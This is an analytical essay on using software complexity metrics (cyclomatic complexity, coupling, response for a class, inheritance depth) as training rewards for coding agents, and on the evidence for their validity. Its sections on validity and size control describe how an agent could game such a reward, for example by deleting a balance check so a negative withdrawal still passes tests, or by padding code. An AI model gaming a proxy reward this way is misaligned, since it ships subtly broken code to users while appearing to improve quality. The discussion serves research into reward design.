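# Software complexity metrics as training targets for coding agents

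## The metrics and what a training target requires of them

Software complexity metrics are numbers that an analysis tool computes from source code without running it. The best known, cyclomatic complexity, dates from 1976 and counts the independent paths through a piece of code. Others, from the early 1990s, measure how the classes of an object-oriented program depend on one another and how deeply they inherit. Software teams have long used these metrics to find code that is likely to contain defects or be expensive to change. Coding agents are language models that read a repository, edit its files and run commands with little supervision. A developer training one could include the metrics in the score that training maximizes.

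Complexity metrics have some appeal as training targets because the usual reward, for passing tests, leaves out maintainability, meaning how easily and safely someone can understand the code and change it later. Developers train coding agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a solution and earns a reward if it passes the tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and finds that running the code is the main reward for generating programs, repairing them and resolving issues in repositories. A passing test shows only that the code behaves as the test expects, and code that passes can still be hard to maintain. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repository issues, by September 2026. The same review cites a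 comparison in which agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source Python projects, and twice as "eroded", a measure of structural decay as a program grows.

A structural score looks like a convenient way to fill the gap because it takes little time to compute, needs no human rater, and gives the same result every time for the same code. Whether training on it would make code easier to maintain depends on what the metrics measure and what kind of evidence supports them.

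### Complexity in projects that adopted an agent

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied how agents affect whole projects. They searched GitHub for the configuration files that users of the code editor Cursor commit to their repositories, and took the first such commit as the date of adoption. They found 806 such projects with at least ten stars and compared them with 1,380 projects that had never adopted Cursor but had similar histories of activity and the same main programming language. Their difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the adopters over the same months, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. The design assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without Cursor, and their trends showed no sign of diverging in the months before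 adoption.

Adopters added about 29% more lines of code per month on average, but mostly in the first two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30.3% and code complexity by 41.6%, and both increases lasted. The study measured complexity with SonarQube's version of cognitive complexity, a later metric related to cyclomatic complexity that adds weight for nesting and for breaks in the linear flow of code.

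These are totals for a whole codebase, so they tend to rise as the codebase grows. When He and colleagues modelled how size, speed and quality influence one another from month to month, the growth of the codebase accounted for most of the rise in both measures. Cursor's separate effect on warnings disappeared, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. Most of the headline figure therefore reflects more code, and a smaller part reflects code that is more tangled than its size would suggest. A structural reward might remove that smaller part, which may matter because, in the same model, a rise in complexity led to fewer added lines the following month.

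The data end in August 2025, several generations of models ago, and the researchers did not know how heavily each project used the tool. The increases were larger in projects where the people who edited Cursor's files also made at least 80% of the commits. He et al. also raise a doubt that applies to every metric below: these measures were designed for human-written code, and nobody has established that they penalize the right things in machine-written code.

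### Cyclomatic complexity

In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) objected to limiting modules by length. A 50-line program can consist of 25 consecutive IF-THEN statements, and since each can go either way, it has 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, distinct paths, of which nobody will test more than a few. Counting all paths doesn't give a useful measure, because a single loop can make the number infinite. McCabe therefore counted *linearly independent* paths, which is the number of paths in a smallest set from which every other path can be formed by addition and subtraction.

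The calculation starts from a control-flow graph, in which each node is a block of statements that always run in sequence and each edge is a possible move from one block to another. With E edges, N nodes and P separate graphs (one for each function), the complexity is

V = E − N + 2P.

A program with two IF statements in a row has four possible routes: through both bodies, the first only, the second only, or neither. If each route is written as a list of the edges it uses, the "both" route equals "first only" plus "second only" minus "neither". Three routes therefore generate all four, and the complexity is 3. By the same reasoning, the program with 25 IFs has a complexity of 26.

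For a single ordinary function, the formula reduces to the number of decisions plus one. McCabe preferred to count each condition, so `if a and b` adds two, because a programmer could write it as one IF inside another. A case statement with N branches adds N − 1. Statements that do not branch add nothing, so a function of 200 consecutive assignments has a complexity of 1. McCabe advised splitting or rewriting any module above 10, a limit he called reasonable "but not magical", and he exempted long case statements from it.

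### Coupling, response and inheritance

Object-oriented programs group data and the functions that work on it, called methods, into classes. Much of the difficulty of changing such a program comes from the relationships between classes, which cyclomatic complexity does not measure. *Towards a metrics suite for object oriented design* (Chidamber and Kemerer, 1991) proposed a set of class-level measures, three of which are relevant here.

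Coupling between objects (CBO) is the number of other classes that a class uses or is used by, where "using" means calling a method or accessing a field. Response for a class (RFC) is the number of distinct methods that can run in response to a message to the class. In practice, one counts the class's own methods plus the different methods they call. Depth of inheritance tree (DIT) is the length of the longest chain of parent classes above a class. SDSU's *CS 696*, a university course on object-oriented design, gives the usual argument for DIT, which is that a deeper class probably inherits more methods and so becomes more complex.

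These definitions are less precise than they seem. Child, Rosner and Counsell's *A Comparison and Evaluation of Variants in the Coupling Between Objects Metric* examines the disagreements over how to define CBO. Chidamber and Kemerer's 1991 version ignored coupling between a class and its own ancestors or descendants, but their 1994 revision counted it. Child and colleagues examined the documentation of six tools. Four count the classes that a class uses or merely mentions, but not the classes that use it. Only one tool appeared to follow the 1994 definition. When they computed the variants for one large Java system, some were associated with defects and others were not.

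### All four metrics on one program

The following Python program has three classes. `Account` holds a balance, `Savings` is a kind of account that earns interest, and `Transfer` moves money between accounts.

```python
class Account:
    balance = 0

    def deposit(self, amount):
        if amount > 0:
            self.balance += amount

    def withdraw(self, amount):
        if amount > 0 and amount <= self.balance:
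            self.balance -= amount
            return True
        return False

class Savings(Account):
    rate = 0.02

    def add_interest(self):
        self.deposit(self.balance * self.rate)

class Transfer:
    def run(self, source: Account, target: Account, amount):
        if source.withdraw(amount):
            target.deposit(amount)
            return True
        return False
```

The graph of `withdraw` has five nodes: the check that the amount is positive, the check against the balance, the block that subtracts and returns True, the block that returns False, and the exit. It has six edges, because each check has two ways out and each block leads to the exit. Its complexity is therefore 6 − 5 + 2 = 3, which is also the number of conditions plus one. `deposit` and `run` have one decision each and a complexity of 2, and `add_interest` has no decisions and a complexity of 1. The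 four graphs together have 14 edges and 14 nodes, so the program's complexity is 14 − 14 + 2 × 4 = 8, the sum of its methods' complexities.

Under the 1994 rule for CBO, `Account` is coupled to two classes, because `Savings` calls its `deposit` method and `Transfer` calls both of its methods. `Savings` and `Transfer` are each coupled only to `Account`. `Transfer` has an RFC of 3 because it has one method of its own and calls two others. `Savings` has an RFC of 2 because it has `add_interest` and calls `deposit`. `Account` also has an RFC of 2, because it has two methods that call nothing. Not counting Python's root class, only `Savings` has a parent, so its DIT is 1 and the other two classes have a DIT of 0.

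| Class | Cyclomatic complexity (sum of methods) | CBO | RFC | DIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `Account` | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| `Savings` | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| `Transfer` | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Other counting rules give different numbers for the same code. Under the 1991 rule, the CBO of `Account` falls to 1, and a tool that counts only outgoing use reports 0. SciTools' *Chidamber & Kemerer*, documentation for the analysis tool Understand, maps RFC to a simpler count that leaves out methods called in other classes, which would give `Transfer` an RFC of 1. A person reading a report can allow for such differences, but training fits the agent's code to whichever rule the tool implements.

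The table also suggests that cyclomatic complexity tracks code length, a problem throughout the literature. The metric ranks the classes in the same order as their lines of code, which number 10 for `Account`, 6 for `Transfer` and 4 for `Savings`.

### How a score becomes a training signal

In a now common form of reinforcement learning, the model samples a group of solutions to the same task and a scorer gives each one a reward, r. Training then compares each solution with its own group. Masud and colleagues call this family of methods GRPO-style, after Group Relative Policy Optimization. The standard comparison is

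advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

An update makes the model more likely to produce solutions with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative advantage. Suppose two of four solutions pass the tests, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

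Now suppose that a developer adds a light penalty, 0.01 for each point of cyclomatic complexity, and that all four solutions pass with complexities of 3, 5, 5 and 7. The rewards are 0.97, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.93. Dividing by their small standard deviation turns these slight differences into advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A penalty fifty times as heavy would give the same advantages, because the weight cancels. So on tasks that the agent already solves every time, the structural score provides the entire training signal, however small its weight. Some versions of the method skip the division, so the weight still affects the size of the advantages, but the structural score is still all that distinguishes one passing solution from another. A metric that developers meant as a tie-breaker can therefore end up providing most of the training signal, so it needs to favor the code they actually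 want.

### What "valid" can mean

Researchers have called these metrics valid for decades, but they have meant different things by "valid". *Software Metrics Validation Criteria*, by Meneely, Smith and Williams, reviewed 20 papers on how to validate a metric and found 47 different criteria, some of which contradict each other. It concluded that researchers should choose the criteria that fit the metric's intended use. When the choice is between flagging code and training an agent, most of the disagreement is about three claims.

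The weakest evidence is *association*, where code with a high value of the metric tends to have a worse outcome, such as more defects. For example, McCabe measured 24 Fortran subroutines from a real-time graphics system, many of them far above his complexity limit of 10, and found that their ranking by complexity closely matched the project members' ranking by reliability. The project members had given him those subroutines because they were troublesome. The rankings would also have matched if the more complex subroutines were simply the longer ones.

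A stronger claim is *added information*, which means that the metric still tracks the outcome among pieces of code of equal size. Meneely and colleagues list this as non-collinearity. Their example of a metric that fails is a complexity measure that explains nothing more once the model includes code size.

The strongest is a *causal effect*, meaning that changing the metric changes the outcome. A correlation cannot establish this, even after adjusting for size. The papers in the review that require a causal effect call for a properly controlled experiment.

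The literature has focused mainly on prediction. Going by the citations that Meneely and colleagues give, eight of the 20 papers discuss whether a metric can predict a quality outcome, two call for a causal relationship, and one considers whether the metric survives an adjustment for confounding factors. Some of this focus was deliberate. *Theoretical and Empirical Validation of Software Product Measures* (Briand, El Emam and Morasca, 1995) argues that an empirical validation need only aim for statistical significance. It reasonably points out that human factors and much else also affect defects, so no single measure will explain most of them. But significance is easy to obtain from a lot of data. A large project has thousands of files, and by the paper's own table, 854 observations are enough to detect a correlation of 0.1 nine times out of ten. Such a correlation accounts for 1% of the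 variation.

In the same paper, Briand and colleagues discuss which scale of measurement coupling needs, using an example of a question they call quite common: if a better design technique cut coupling by 10%, how much would defect density fall? This is also a causal question, and a regression on existing modules does not answer it, however strong the fit, because modules that differ in coupling probably differ in many other ways too.

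A team can use a complexity metric to flag risky files without knowing whether complexity causes defects. Suppose a billing module has many branches and many defects, both because tax law is intricate. A team with time to review ten files would do well to include that one, so an association with defects is enough to make the metric useful. If sorting by length would have found the same file, the metric needs to add information beyond size to be worth computing.

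Using the metric as a reward does require this. Training rewards the agent for producing a billing module with fewer branches, but the tax law that the module implements stays the same. If the intricacy of the rules caused the defects, lowering the score won't reduce them, and the agent may lower it by leaving out a rule.

An agent can also lower the metric through edits that affect the code in different ways. In `withdraw`, which has a complexity of 3, it could extract one of the checks into a well-named method, which brings `withdraw` down to 2 and might help a reader. It could rewrite the condition as `0 < amount <= self.balance`, which is equivalent in Python and which a tool that counts `and` operators would score as 2. Or it could delete the check that the amount is positive, which also gives 2 but lets a customer withdraw −50 and so add 50 to the balance. Unless a test tries a negative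 amount, all three versions pass and earn the same reward for that method. A causal effect of complexity on maintainability would have to be an average over edits like these, and that average depends on which edits the agent tends to make. Programmers who fix the faulty version also *raise* its complexity from 2 to 3, whereas under trackability, one of the criteria in the review by Meneely and colleagues, a metric should improve when the quality it is tied to improves.

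So a training target needs a causal effect that holds up under optimization. The published correlations come mostly from code whose human writers were not trying to minimize the metric. Training, by contrast, samples many solutions and favours whichever ones score best, including kinds of code that were rare or absent in the validation data. The metric is then a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality the developer wants, and it can be gamed by improving the score without improving the quality. Meneely and colleagues call the property that would prevent this "non-exploitability" and trace it to a single paper from 1978. They illustrate its absence with developers who pad their code to look productive.

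### Defects, later changes and time

All three claims refer to an outcome, and the studies also differ in which outcome they use. Briand and colleagues point out that cyclomatic complexity has concrete meaning only through its relation to something people care about. Here that is maintainability, which is no easier to observe directly than complexity. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a construct, which is the abstract property, from an indicator, which is an observable signal that researchers believe is related to the construct. Validation studies compare a metric with an indicator but tend to report the result as if it were about the construct.

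Defect counts are a common choice, but they include only the defects that somebody found, recorded and traced to a particular file, so heavily used and heavily tested code looks worse than code that nobody runs. They also mainly measure correctness, and a module with no known defects can still be one that no programmer wants to work on.

Other studies count later changes. Li and Henry (1993) tested Chidamber and Kemerer's metrics against how often programmers changed each class. *A Validation of Object-Oriented Design Metrics as Quality Indicators* (Basili, Briand and Melo, 1995) tests the same suite as predictors of fault-prone classes and describes this work as complementary to the 1993 study. A metric could predict one without predicting the other. Frequent change is also ambiguous. Programmers may return to a class because it keeps breaking, because customers keep asking for new features,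 or because it is the easiest place to make a change. They may leave a class alone because it is finished or because they are afraid to change it.

The time someone needs to understand or modify a piece of code is the closest measure of its maintainability. This time varies with the person and the task as much as with the code, and it is expensive to collect because people have to work on set tasks. Experiments therefore often use students and small programs. Briand and colleagues warn that such experiments may not show a relationship that exists among professionals working on large systems. They add that if all the programs in a study are easy to maintain, there is too little variation for any metric to explain.

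The older validation studies concern code that human programmers wrote and maintained. If agents do most of the later maintenance, the relevant measures become whether an agent can make the next change correctly and how much computation it uses in the attempt. A structure that slows a person down may not slow an agent by the same amount.

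## Why code size must be removed before a metric can be judged

A 1,000-line class usually has more branches, calls more methods and depends on more classes than a 50-line class. It also tends to have more defects, because its programmers had more opportunities to make a mistake. Any count that grows with length will therefore correlate with defects, even one that has nothing to do with quality, such as the number of times the letter "e" occurs. Statisticians call size a *confounder* here because it influences both the metric and the number of defects, which creates a correlation between them.

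*The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) illustrates the problem with 220 imaginary classes, half of them highly coupled. Of the 110 highly coupled classes, 91 have a defect, compared with 19 of the other 110. The odds of a defect are therefore 91 to 19 for the highly coupled classes and 19 to 91 for the rest. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 22.9, which looks like overwhelming evidence against coupling.

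They then separate the large classes from the small ones. Among the large classes, 90 of the 99 highly coupled ones have a defect, as do 10 of the 11 others, or 91% in both cases. Among the small classes, 1 of the 11 highly coupled ones has a defect, as do 9 of the 99 others, or 9% in both cases. Coupling makes no difference within either group. It seemed to matter only because 99 of the 110 highly coupled classes were large.

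### Partial correlation

A comparison among pieces of code of equal size is a *size control*. Real code comes in every length, so sorting it into two groups would leave a lot of variation in size within each. Partial correlation avoids the sorting. It predicts the metric from size and the outcome from size, and then correlates the two sets of prediction errors. For a metric M, defects D and size S, the result depends only on the three ordinary correlations:

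r(MD, given S) = (r(MD) − r(MS) × r(SD)) / √((1 − r(MS)²) × (1 − r(SD)²)).

Suppose that a metric has a correlation of 0.5 with defects and 0.8 with size, and that size has a correlation of 0.6 with defects. If size were the only link between the metric and defects, their correlation would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The observed 0.5 is barely higher, and the formula gives

(0.5 − 0.48) / √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.02 / 0.48 ≈ 0.04.

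The metric alone accounts for 25% of the variation in defects (the square of its 0.5 correlation with them). Among code of equal size, it accounts for less than 0.2%. A metric with the same correlation with defects but a correlation of only 0.4 with size would have a partial correlation of 0.35 with defects, controlling for size.

Size control also has two weaknesses that matter for the studies below. First, when a metric follows size closely, little of its variation remains after the control, so small errors have large effects. If the correlation with defects in the example had been 0.55 instead of 0.5, the partial correlation would have been 0.15, more than three times as high. Second, lines of code measure size imperfectly, because two classes of 100 lines can differ a great deal in how much code is on each line. A metric that reflects this difference may stay correlated with defects after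 the control and still be measuring size.

### El Emam's test on a telecommunications system

By the late 1990s, several studies had reported that Chidamber and Kemerer's metrics could predict which classes were defective. El Emam and colleagues objected that almost all of these studies had tested one metric at a time and had not accounted for class size. They tested 174 classes from a C++ communication software framework that developers were reusing to build commercial switching systems. The framework's developers had traced failures reported by users in the field to 192 defects in 70 of these classes. The outcome they tried to predict was whether a class had at least one such defect.

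For each metric, El Emam and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions to estimate the odds that a class is defective, one using the metric alone and the other adding the class's lines of code. Each multiplier below is the factor by which the odds change when the metric rises by one standard deviation, so a multiplier of 1 means no relationship.

| Metric | Rank correlation with lines of code | Multiplier, metric alone | Multiplier, with size in the model |
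| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted methods per class (WMC) | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Response for a class (RFC) | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods added by a subclass | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Coupling between objects (CBO) | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Lack of cohesion | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| Depth of inheritance tree (DIT) | 0.10 | 0.94 | not fitted |
| Average parameters per method | 0.27 | 1.00 | not fitted |

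WMC here is the sum of the cyclomatic complexities of a class's methods. Lack of cohesion is the number of pairs of methods in a class that share no data, minus the number of pairs that do. Three more metrics had too few non-zero values to analyze. The last two metrics in the table showed no relationship with defects even before the control for size.

The first four metrics in the table had clear associations with defects when tested alone, and lack of cohesion had a borderline one. None of the five was significant once lines of code were added to the model. Size remained associated with defects in every case, and one standard deviation more code multiplied the odds of a defect by between 1.9 and 2.8, depending on which metric was also in the model. El Emam and colleagues also adjusted for the main programmer in the 159 classes where they could identify one, and the pattern stayed the same.

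After controlling for size, the study no longer provides evidence that these metrics measure anything else, but its 174 classes are too few to show that they measure only size. The published coefficients and p-values imply that the 95% confidence interval after the control is roughly 0.7 to 1.5 for CBO's multiplier and 0.3 to 1.9 for WMC's. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect, but they also include the original multipliers of 1.39 for CBO and 1.74 for WMC.

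El Emam and colleagues wrote that other data might still support the metrics. When they reanalyzed an earlier study of 32 C++ classes, several design measures, such as the number of states in a class's state model, were still associated with defects after they controlled for size. They drew conclusions only about defects, not about the effort of changing code. They also noted that a design guideline, such as a maximum for coupling, requires evidence of a causal relationship, which neither their study nor the ones they criticized could provide. A reward for low coupling enforces such a guideline automatically, so it requires the same evidence.

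### Whether size is a cause or a result of the design

Evanco (2003) objected to the 2001 paper in the same journal. *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"* argued that a confounder must causally precede the variable it confounds, and that size does not. Many object-oriented metrics can be measured from a design, before there is any code to count. Adding size to the model may then misspecify it.

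Suppose that a designer connects an invoicing class to eight other classes. The invoicing class then needs extra code to convert data between them, and those extra lines contain defects. The coupling caused the defects by making the class longer. Size is then a *mediator*, a step between cause and outcome. Comparing classes of equal length would show no effect of coupling, even though a design with fewer connections would have had fewer defects.

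Partial correlation cannot distinguish these two situations, because the formula uses the same three numbers in both. In the example above, 0.48 of the 0.5 correlation is spurious if size is a confounder, but is the metric's real effect if size is a mediator.

Evanco's argument from timing is also inconclusive. Designers usually know how much a class has to do before its code exists, even if they can't yet count its lines. An invoicing class that must handle twenty tax rules will be long and have many connections, whoever designs it. Lines of code therefore reflect both the required functionality, which comes before the design, and any further code the design makes necessary. Controlling for size removes the effects of both, so if both exist, the effect of improving the design probably lies between the raw figure and the controlled one.

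If coupling does harm only by making code longer, reducing it helps only when the code gets shorter. An agent trained to reduce coupling could route a class's calls through a new intermediate class, which would improve the original class's score but make the program longer.

Later researchers tried to estimate how much of each metric's association with defects is explained by size. According to *Does class size matter?* (Tahir, Bennin and colleagues, 2021), Zhou and colleagues (2014) analyzed six open-source systems and found that size explained part of the association. Like El Emam's group, they recommended always controlling for size. Tahir and colleagues doubted the earlier study's significance test because it assumes a normal distribution, and the data are likely to be heavily skewed. They analyzed 23 Java systems, with 11,444 classes and 6,603 defects, using the bootstrap, which avoids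 this assumption by re-estimating the effects in thousands of random resamples of the data.

A metric's total association with defects has an indirect part, which runs through size, and a direct part, which remains when the model includes the logarithm of lines of code. The split varied greatly between systems. In Mylyn, a task manager for the programming environment Eclipse, practically all of RFC's association with the number of defects ran through size. In Xerces, a library for reading XML files, about a third of it was direct.

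Tahir and colleagues report that size mediated the association between CBO and the number of defects in 13 of the 23 systems, more than for any other metric, and they conclude that CBO is the metric most vulnerable to size. But they counted a system only if the direct part of the association, the part not mediated by size, was also significant, so CBO was still associated with defects in all 13 systems after controlling for size. WMC met the same criterion in only two. CBO therefore met El Emam's standard more often than any other metric.

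Calling this analysis "mediation" also assumes that the metric affects size and not the reverse. The regressions do not test this assumption, so they leave open Evanco's question about which comes first.

### Whether anything besides size is reliable

A metric that predicts defects in some systems but not others would make a poor general reward, since an agent works on many different codebases. Lalouche (2017) examined this problem in a doctoral thesis on the reliability of metrics, using principal component analysis to condense many overlapping metrics into a few uncorrelated components. Earlier work had interpreted such components as size, coupling and complexity. Lalouche found that only the size component was consistent across projects. The others were inconsistent even between versions of the same project. If "complexity" is a different mixture of measurements in each codebase, then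 a correlation between complexity and defects in one codebase is weak evidence of a correlation in another.

*Revisiting the debate* (Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) summarizes Gil and Lalouche's (2017) argument that size is the only valid metric. Gil and Lalouche studied how prone files were to change and concluded that any other metric correlates with later changes only because it correlates with size. They also criticized the common practice of controlling for size by dividing a metric by the number of lines.

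Chowdhury and colleagues expected this shortcut to work and were surprised when it did not. For cyclomatic complexity, much of the problem comes from its definition, which adds one to the number of decisions. If code has exactly one decision in every ten lines, a method of L lines has a complexity of 1 + L/10, or 10 + 100/L per 100 lines. That is 20 for a method of 10 lines, 12 for one of 50 lines and 10.5 for one of 200 lines. The branching is equally dense in all three, but the shortest method appears almost twice as complex as the longest. In the data, 56 methods had a complexity of 200 per 100 lines because each was a single line containing one conditional expression.

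Since most methods are short, this distortion dominates the results. Complexity per line correlated negatively with both size and the number of later revisions, which could mislead an analyst into concluding that complex code needs less maintenance. Leaving out the constant reduced the problem but did not remove it. Dividing by length removes the influence of size only if the metric grows in proportion to length, and few metrics do. A 100-line method, for instance, is rarely ten times as deeply nested as a 10-line method. A reward based on complexity per line would have the same bias, and an agent could increase its reward by padding the code.

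### The case for the metrics: 730,000 Java methods

Chowdhury and colleagues nevertheless defended the metrics. They suspected that earlier work had measured units of code that were too large, since cyclomatic complexity correlates less strongly with length in single methods than in whole files. Pooling projects with different development practices could also hide a relationship that exists within each project. They therefore traced the history of 733,577 Java methods in 47 open-source projects and analyzed each project separately. To compare methods of different ages fairly, they kept the roughly 600,000 that were at least two years old and counted only changes made in each method's first two years.

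They used four measures of change: the number of revisions, the number of lines added or deleted, the number of lines added, and the edit distance, which is the number of characters that differ between successive versions. The seven metrics included cyclomatic complexity, the depth of nested blocks and the number of calls to other methods. Two others were composites. One was a readability score. The other was the Maintainability Index, which they computed as

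171 − 16.2 × ln(L) − 5.2 × ln(V) − 0.23 × G,

where L is the number of lines of code, G is the cyclomatic complexity, and V is the Halstead volume, a measure of length based on how many symbols the code contains and how many of them are different.

They first fitted a regression that predicts the amount of change from code size alone. They then added one metric, checked whether its coefficient was statistically significant, and calculated the percentage by which the fit improved. A metric that only repeats the information in the line count should improve the fit very little.

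All seven metrics improved the fit for all four measures of change. For the number of revisions, readability improved it by at least 10% in more than 80% of the projects, and at least doubled it in 20% of them. The Maintainability Index improved it even more. Chowdhury and colleagues concluded that metrics are useful predictors of maintenance effort even after controlling for size, which they said refutes the claim that only size matters.

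These percentages are relative to the model with size alone. If size explains 2% of the variation in revisions and adding a metric raises this to 4%, that is a 100% improvement, but 96% of the variation remains unexplained. If size explains 40%, a 10% improvement brings the total to 44%, which adds twice as many percentage points. Without the underlying scores, the published gains could be large or negligible. Statistical significance doesn't help much either, because the larger projects have tens of thousands of methods, and with that many even a negligible gain can be significant.

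The two best metrics, the Maintainability Index and readability, may improve a regression on size because each is partly a curved function of length. The Maintainability Index contains the logarithm of lines of code. If change rises quickly with length at first and then levels off, a straight line through size will fit poorly, and the logarithm will improve the fit without adding any new information. Readability may benefit in the same way. The score was developed on snippets of at most 11 lines, and in the Java data it falls quickly as methods get longer and then hardly varies beyond about 32 lines.

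The results for longer methods are consistent with this suspicion. When Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the test on methods of more than 32 lines, readability improved the prediction of edit distance in only four projects. Nesting depth also lost much of its predictive value. They attribute both declines to a lack of variation, since nearly all long methods get a low readability score, and nesting depth records only the deepest point. Cyclomatic complexity and the number of calls lost less of their predictive value, because both can keep growing with the method. Neither includes the logarithm of length in its formula, so they are better evidence that metrics can contain information beyond size than the metrics with the largest gains.

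The results also depended on the outcome measured, and nesting depth predicted edit distance especially well. Chowdhury and colleagues note that edit distance counts spaces, so it reflects whether a change was made inside an indented block. They see this as an advantage because changes to nested code are more likely to introduce defects. Counting spaces also means that a deeply nested line is scored as a larger edit simply because it begins with more of them.

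Even a large improvement in fit would show only that a metric adds information, not that lowering it would reduce the effort of later changes. To estimate that effect, researchers would have to restructure code without changing its behavior, then measure how much effort later changes take.

### A test on applications built around language models

*Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) controls for code size in a newer kind of software, which mixes ordinary code with prompts to a language model. The study does not separate code that agents wrote from code that people wrote. Its unit of analysis is the component, usually a class that connects a prompt to the tools the model may call. The sample has 118 components from 18 open-source repositories, with a median length of 200 lines.

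Xu and colleagues extracted three outcomes from the commit history: how many parts of a component developers had fixed at least twice, how many different months it had changed in, and how many people had changed it. They tested 11 established metrics and 41 new ones, such as the number of places where the code calls the model. A metric passed if it had a significant partial correlation with all three outcomes, controlling for the logarithm of lines of code. With 118 components, this requires a correlation of at least 0.18.

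Only ten metrics passed, and 42 failed. Xu and colleagues attribute 32 of the failures to measuring the wrong property and four to a lack of variation, which leaves six that failed because they followed size. Yet they present the failures mainly as proxies for size. Many of the 42 were also untried ideas about prompts that may never have shown a correlation, even before controlling for size.

The established metrics provide a clearer test, and eight of the 11 failed, including cyclomatic complexity, CBO and DIT. Controlling for size reduced cyclomatic complexity's average correlation with the three outcomes from 0.39 to 0.06. It kept a partial correlation of 0.19 with repeated fixes, just above the threshold, but had none with the number of active months or contributors. Repeated fixes are the closest of the three to a count of defects. The other two partly measure how much attention a component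 gets, and a component central to a popular product gets a lot of attention however well it is written.

RFC was the strongest of the established metrics, with an average correlation of 0.49 before size control and 0.30 after it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to RFC counting different methods, which measures what they call "structural breadth". Two components of the same length can involve 5 different methods or 30, depending on how the designer divided up the work, whereas branches tend to accumulate as code gets longer. Most of the new metrics that passed also count distinct things. The other two established metrics that passed are both Halstead measures of how many symbols the code contains, and they probably passed because they capture some of the size that a line count misses.

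RFC's partial correlation of 0.30 is modest in absolute terms. RFC accounts for about 9% of the variation that remains after controlling for size, and cyclomatic complexity accounts for less than 1%.

The results also depend on how a tool counts. The traditional attribute count, which includes only attributes that a class sets up in its constructor, had an average partial correlation of −0.20 with the outcomes. When Xu and colleagues instead counted the attributes that a class uses in its other methods, the correlation was +0.33. Two reasonable ways to count attributes would thus reward an agent for opposite changes.

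Xu and colleagues then repeated the analysis on 20 components from six other repositories. Cyclomatic complexity had a negative partial correlation with the outcomes, and RFC's fell to 0.08. The revised attribute count reached 0.44, which they take as evidence that this metric generalizes. But 20 components are too few to show that the attribute count generalizes or that RFC doesn't, because a partial correlation would have to reach about 0.46 to be significant. RFC's true partial correlation in the new repositories could be zero or the same 0.30 as before.

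## Cyclomatic complexity as a predictor of defects and difficulty

McCabe hoped that cyclomatic complexity would identify modules that are difficult to test or maintain, but his paper develops only the connection with testing. He treated a module's complexity as the minimum number of paths to test and told programmers to compare it with the number they had tested. If a module has a complexity of 3 and they have tested two paths, either they need another test or the module contains an unnecessary decision.

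Suppose a function checks whether a customer is a member to set a discount, then checks whether the discount is above zero to choose which message to print. Only two of the four paths through these checks can run, because members always get a discount and other customers never do. A programmer can move the messages into the first check and delete the second. This simplifies the code without changing what it does, and lowers its cyclomatic complexity from 3 to 2.

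### How 10 became a quality rule

McCabe set his limit of 10 to keep modules small enough for programmers to test every independent path. He based it on practice on his projects rather than defect data. He noticed that some programmers untrained in structured programming consistently wrote code with a complexity between 3 and 7, which he considered quite well structured. Others often wrote modules with a complexity of 40 or 50 and told him there was no other way to write them.

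Twenty years later, NIST, the US standards agency, published *Structured Testing* (1996), a guide that McCabe wrote with Arthur Watson. They wanted developers either to keep each module's complexity at or below 10 or to explain in writing why they had exceeded it. They accepted limits as high as 15 for organizations with advantages such as experienced staff and a comprehensive test plan. They no longer considered the number of tests a major reason for the limit, and justified it mainly by complexity's correlation with reliability, maintainability and understandability.

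Watson and McCabe also describe an early case of gaming the metric. One developer turned McCabe's exemption for long case statements into a "modified" score that divided a module's complexity by the number of branches in its case statements. The developer could then add a useless ten-branch case statement to a module with a complexity of 90 and report a score of 10.

A maximum of 10 is still the default in Checkstyle, which checks Java code against a team's rules, and in the Java inspection in JetBrains' 2026 development tools. In the largest survey of the metric, described below in the discussion of code length, 97% of Java methods and 86% of C functions were already under that limit.

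A reward that penalizes only functions above 10 would therefore rarely affect training, while one that penalizes every point of complexity would affect nearly all code, including functions that McCabe would have approved of. His argument does not imply that a function with a complexity of 3 is better than one with 6.

### Shepperd's objections

Shepperd, in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric* (1988), argued that the metric had weak theoretical foundations and a poor record of prediction. Several of the theoretical objections still hold because they follow from the metric's definition. Every decision has the same weight, so three IF statements in a row and three nested ones both have a complexity of 4, although the nested ones require a reader to keep more conditions in mind. An IF with an ELSE branch counts the same as one without. Good style doesn't reliably lower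 the score either. Shepperd cites Evangelist's test of 26 rules from a well-known book on programming style, only two of which always reduce cyclomatic complexity.

Shepperd's most important theoretical objection concerns what happens when a programmer divides a program into functions. Each new function adds one to the program's total complexity, even if the result is easier to understand. The total falls only if the new function replaces duplicated decisions. If a programmer moves a passage with d decisions into its own function, and the program had u copies of that passage, the total changes by

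1 − d × (u − 1).

Moving a validation check with three decisions out of four places and into a shared function lowers total cyclomatic complexity by 8, but moving it out of only one place raises the total by 1. Moving code without decisions into its own function also raises the total by 1, however many copies the function replaces. These increases are a serious problem for any reward that adds up complexity over a file or project. They don't affect McCabe's own rule, which limits each module separately and so encourages programmers to split the largest ones.

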